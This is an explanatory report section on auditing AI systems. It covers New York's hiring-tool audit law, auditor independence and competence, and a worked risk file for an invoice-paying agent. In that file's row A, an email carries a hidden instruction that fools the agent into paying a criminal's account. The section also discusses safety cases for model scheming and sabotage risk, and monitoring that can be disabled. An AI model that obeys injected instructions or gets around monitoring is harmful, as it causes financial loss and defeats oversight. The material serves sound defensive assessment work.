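New York City has required audits of some hiring software since 2023, so researchers have been able to study how an audit law works. Under Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to choose candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The main measure is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no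 minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, unless another law forbids it.

This is an audit of the system, but it covers a single failure mode. A tool that rejected good candidates at random would get a ratio close to 1.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no report uses no such tool, has decided the law does not apply, or is breaking the law. An employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that it is exempt, so the published ratios are probably better than average.

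For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in these audits. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, and interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Different readings of the law may explain some of the gap, but it is too wide for a company to treat the department's silence as approval.

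### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the qualities an evaluator needs. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR mostly meets this standard. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. But AI companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing them would hurt its work.

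The field is also small. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) mentions that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI, another company METR evaluates. There is no sign that this has affected METR's work, but rules for financial auditors cover close family ties because outsiders can't check such things. Mother Jones also notes that companies still decide whether to grant access, which leaves evaluators far less independent than bank examiners. A company can therefore respond to a harsh review by choosing another reviewer.

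The best evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as meeting the limit when it did not, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the change in payment alone. Judging an AI agent is also much harder than measuring smoke, which leaves an agent's auditor more room to be lenient.

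A company can't easily reproduce this arrangement on its own, but a large customer could by choosing the auditor for the invoice agent, paying the fee, and having a second auditor repeat the work on a few rows.

### Whether the auditor is competent

An independent auditor can still miss a fault. The auditor of the invoice agent has to understand both payment fraud and language models, and few people do. An accountant, for example, might not think to check whether the agent's memory was empty between test runs. Two auditors with different expertise may therefore do better than one.

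Formal qualifications are one guide to an auditor's competence, and ISO/IEC 42006 will probably make them more uniform among certifiers. A practical test would be more informative. Whoever commissions the audit can plant a few faults in a copy of the system, such as a type of payment that bypasses the bank-details check, a test report for the wrong model version, and a listed owner who left the company last year. The auditor should know that faults have been planted but not what they are. An auditor who finds only one of the three has probably missed some of the real faults too.

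## What the assessment file should contain

An auditor who asks about row A will want to see the report on the repeated test, the log of held payments and who can edit the supplier record. If three departments keep these separately, some will probably be missing or out of date. The company should keep them in one file, together with the reasoning that connects them. The eleven items below cover most of what regulators and auditors ask for.

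| Item | Question it answers | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| System description and boundary | What exactly did the team assess? | "An assistant built on a leading AI model" |
| Intended use and foreseeable misuse | What is the agent for, and how might people misuse it? | "Automates accounts", with nothing on who can write to the mailbox |
| Method, participants and competence | Who looked for failures, and how? | "A cross-functional team held a workshop" |
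| Worksheet | How can the agent fail, and why? | Twenty versions of "inaccurate output" |
| Acceptance criteria | How much risk will the company tolerate? | "Risks must be low", or a limit dated after the scores |
| Safeguards with owners | What stops each failure, and who keeps it working? | "Human oversight", owned by "IT" |
| Test reports | Do the safeguards work? | "Extensive testing found no issues" |
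| Residual risk and its acceptance | What risk is left, and who agreed to it? | A signature with no figure beside it |
| Monitoring plan | How would the company find out that it was wrong? | "We review performance regularly" |
| Change log | Does the file still match the running agent? | A list of edits to the worksheet that omits model updates |
| Known gaps | What has the team failed to establish? | "None" |

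### Row A, from the email to the signature

Row A begins with an email that contains a hidden instruction to pay a real supplier's bill into a criminal's account. The *system description* has to identify everything that handles the email or the money. It includes the model's exact identifier, because a developer can release several versions under one brand name. It also includes the dated text of the agent's instructions, the versions of the mailbox and payment tools, what the memory can store, and the permission to pay up to €5,000. In a software development example from *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the record of a program change lists separate versions for the coding tool, the agent and the model. The invoice team also has to redraw its boundary, because it drew the first one before it had the bank-details check and left out the supplier record and the clerk who maintains that record.

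The *intended use* is to pay genuine invoices from the company's suppliers. Under *foreseeable misuse*, the team notes that anyone can write to the mailbox, and that a manager in a hurry might email the agent asking it to pay someone who hasn't sent an invoice.

The entry on *method and participants* records each participant's role and relevant experience, and who was absent. If nobody who sets up new suppliers took part, that might explain why the first version of the check released payments to suppliers with no account on record. British health software has a more formal arrangement. The *Clinical Safety Case Report* on a standard for personalised care plans explains that a clinical safety officer, who should have taken the health service's training, uses clinical experience to judge the safeguards. The equivalent for row A would be somebody who has investigated payment fraud.

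The worksheet should keep every score that row A has had, because a reader who sees only the latest RPN, 54, can't tell that a test once raised it to 81. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* asks health software suppliers for a log that tracks each hazard from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps.

The finance director, who is outside the project, sets the *acceptance criteria* before the team scores anything. Suppose the limit for payments to false accounts is €5,000 a year. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) says a department's board should sign off such limits and describes setting them as the most challenging part of the work. The toolkit's likelihood scale shows why a limit needs a unit. The lowest score, "rare", means a probability below 5%. If that is a share of invoices, all four rows are rare, including the one with 125 double payments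 a month. If it is the chance of at least one failure in a year, a failure in row A is almost certain, and one in row D, the least frequent, has a chance of about 55%.

Under *safeguards*, row A lists the bank-details check and names the manager who runs the payment software and a deputy for holidays. It also describes what the check does not stop, such as a false account that a clerk has already put on the record. The *test reports* cover both rounds of 1,000 emails, including the three payments that the software released in the first round. They give the versions tested, the number of different emails and the definition of failure.

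The *residual risk* is based on the second round. Even with a clean result, the failure rate could still be 0.3% per false email. With 240 such emails a year and up to €5,000 at stake in each, the average loss could be as high as €3,600 a year, which is within the limit. After the first round it could have been more than €9,000, so the director should have refused to accept the risk then. The director now signs and dates the acceptance, which covers only the listed versions.

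Even careful organisations can leave the approval record unfinished. PRSB's *Epilepsy Information Standard Clinical Safety Case* (2025), from the British body that writes standards for health records, has a clear revision history and lists who reviewed each draft. But its approval table names two approvers without a date or version for either, so a reader can't tell whether they approved it.

The *monitoring plan* has to test the assumption that 20 false emails arrive each month, which the €3,600 figure depends on. At 28 or more, the loss could exceed €5,000, so reaching that number is a reason to reopen the assessment. Somebody has to search a sample of the mailbox to estimate the number, because the agent tries to pay the false account only 4% of the time, or less than once a month, and held payments would therefore miss most of these emails.

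Each held payment still needs a log entry. Suppose that in the third month the agent tries to pay a €3,180 invoice into an account other than the one on record. The entry gives the time, the invoice, both account numbers, the email and the model version. It also names the clerk who phoned the supplier on the number in the contract, learned that the supplier had not changed banks, and cancelled the payment. *Agentic process evidence* quotes the security non-profit OWASP as wanting logs of security-critical actions to record who approved the action, when, its details and the outcome, all of which this entry covers. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems but does not specify a format for an agent's session, so companies must choose their own.

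When the agent's supplier replaces the model, the *change log* entry lists the rows whose evidence depends on the model, including row A. The director's acceptance no longer applies, so the company needs another 1,000 runs and a new signature. It could lower the payment limit until it has them.

Row A has at least two *known gaps*. The testers emptied the agent's memory between runs, so they don't know whether a false account from one email could affect payments weeks later. If it could, each such email might lead to more than one payment, and the €3,600 would be too low. The other gap is that a clerk might believe a forged notice and change the supplier record. Gohar and colleagues' template for recording defeaters suits both gaps. It has fields for the trigger, the part of the system affected, the response and the status, which can be open, mitigated or residual. Gohar and colleagues complain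 that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives nobody anything to investigate. They also warn that a team can fill the list with minor gaps to make a case look robust. A reviewer can check for this by asking whether any gap on the list, if it turned out badly, would change the director's decision.

### What organisations have published

The British government publishes records of its own AI tools. *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 record from the government's science and technology department (DSIT), describes a chatbot that answers questions about public services, in a four-week trial with up to 2,000 users. The system description would satisfy most reviewers because it gives the exact identifiers of both models, the post of the senior official responsible, who can see users' questions, and how long the system stores them.

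The part on risk is much less detailed. The two risks DSIT lists are inaccurate answers and jailbreaking, in which a user gets the chatbot to produce something outside its intended use. For jailbreaking, DSIT reports tests with AISI and admits that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail. For inaccuracy, it says the current version is "beating industry standards" but doesn't name the standards or give an error rate. It gives neither risk a score or a limit. The department may keep these details in internal documents, and they matter less for a chatbot that takes no actions. A company that copied the form for an invoice agent would have to add permissions, payment limits and a way to recover a wrong payment.

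Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the RobotCorp team hoped to reuse, is far more detailed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review on which six people spent about a day a week for three months. The reviewers praised the case's clear argument and its openness about its defeaters. But they could not tell whether "the model" included memory and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case relied on "default oversight" without explaining who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down. It also gave no figure for the remaining risk.

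The reviewers were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they judged it as if it supported a decision. That standard is demanding for what may have been a research paper, but a sentence stating the paper's purpose would have removed the doubt. The invoice file should begin by stating its purpose, for example "This file supports the decision to let the agent pay invoices of up to €5,000 without approval."

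Companies can start from several existing templates. The government toolkit includes a workbook for risks, treatments and owners. The *AI Risk Assessment Template*, an individual's open project, is specific to agents and has fields for an agent's ID, owner, users, data sources and outputs. Ruiz (2026), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis for applications on AWS*, supplies worksheets for software teams, though they rely on the RPN. Lee and colleagues offer reusable safety-case arguments, including one for systems whose model keeps changing, and have tried them on a government system that evaluates tenders. Before asking the builder for more information, a buyer can also look up an agent in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents under six headings, including evaluation and safety.

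### Who can write which part

An invoice agent may involve three companies: one that develops the model, one that builds the agent from it, and one that uses the agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that none of them has complete information. The company using the agent best understands the consequences of a failure, but may not know about limitations that the developer or builder has already found.

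| | Can know | Can't easily see | Should write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | How it trained the model, and how often the model follows hidden instructions in its own tests | The agent's tools and payments | Exact versions, known failures, and test results with the number of cases |
| Agent's builder | Instructions, tools, memory, and how the whole agent behaves in tests | How the developer trained the model, and how the clerks work | System description, most of the worksheet, and tests of the agent |
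| Company using the agent | Its suppliers, its mailbox, its clerks and the losses it can bear | Weaknesses that the other two have found | Limits, its own safeguards, monitoring and sign-off |

A company that builds its own agent does the work of both the builder and the user.

According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the developer sees only what passes through its interface, not the agent's tools or what the agent does with them. The developer could notice a suspicious instruction in an email but could not tell whether any money moved.

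Row A's risk is therefore a product of numbers that different companies hold:

wrong payments per year = false emails per year × share that fool the agent × share that the check misses.

Only the company can count the 240 emails. The builder can measure the 4%, and the developer's results would help predict how a new model might change it. The company or its payment software vendor can test the check. If any of them doesn't share its number, the others have to guess it.

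EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to give builders some documentation, but *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) finds that this is only a high-level subset of what authorities can see. Only the authorities get the detailed account of the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. The paper suggests filling the gap through contracts, though a small builder may lack the bargaining power to get useful terms.

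The assessment file should assign each safeguard to a company that can operate it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that some software providers have used contracts to shift responsibility for risk onto users who lack practical control. For instance, a builder might require customers to verify every bank account but give them no way to hold a payment.

British health software has a good model for dividing the assessment work between maker and customer. One standard, DCB0129, applies to the maker and another, DCB0160, to the hospital or clinic. Concentric Health has published a *Clinical safety case report* on its app for recording patients' consent to treatment, written mainly for the organisations that install the app. It also supplies a *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, in which the healthcare organisation adds its own evidence. Similarly, an invoice agent's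 builder could write the main file once and have each customer add its payment limit, supplier record, clerks' names and sign-off. When the builder changed the model, every customer would know which document to reopen.

### How long the file should be

Published files vary widely in length. The epilepsy case is 21 pages long. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), but it covers catastrophic risks from a family of models. In *What is DCB 0129?*, the consultancy Safehand says the documents for British health software commonly exceed 30,000 words, though the consultancy sells help with writing them.

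Reading 30,000 words takes about two hours at an ordinary speed, which is reasonable for an auditor but more than most finance directors will spend on one agent. The Nimrod's independent adviser signed off reports it had not read, and a long file makes this easier. For an agent with a few functions, a two-page summary with the decision, the limit, the worst rows and the known gaps is probably enough for the person who signs, as long as each figure can be traced to the full record. The test emails and logs can be any length, because nobody has to read them in full.

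### What can be public

Some of the file would help criminals. Of the 1,000 test emails, 40 fooled the agent, and a fraudster would need only those 40. Published emails could also end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognise the test. A criminal who knew the exact payment limit would know how large an invoice could be without a clerk seeing it. The dummy password is useless once anyone knows about it. The company should not disclose the flaw in the check for new suppliers with no account on record until the engineers have corrected it.

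The company can safely describe the check itself, which works just as well against a criminal who knows about it. But such a criminal might target the clerk who maintains the supplier record, so the company should first require a second person to confirm every change to that record. It can also publish the agent's purpose, the model version, the method, most of the failure modes, and the number of test emails and failures in both rounds. Customers would learn a good deal from these.

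Anthropic made a similar distinction in its August report. According to the blog rud.is (2026), the company admits in the public version that its monitoring doesn't cover all use of its agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. Anthropic gives the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The blog describes this as reasonable but still a notable gap in transparency.

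Companies can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing results, so someone outside the company should check what it has removed. Anthropic said it redacted text from its February report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 if the text would make misuse easier, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. It asked reviewers to comment on the redactions as well as the report. METR (2026) saw the original text and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons given for them. Barrett and colleagues' review recommends that developers at least state that the missing evidence exists and explain its role in the argument.

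METR's report on four AI companies opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. After reading the emails that fooled the agent, the invoice company's auditor could put the same statement at the top of the public summary.
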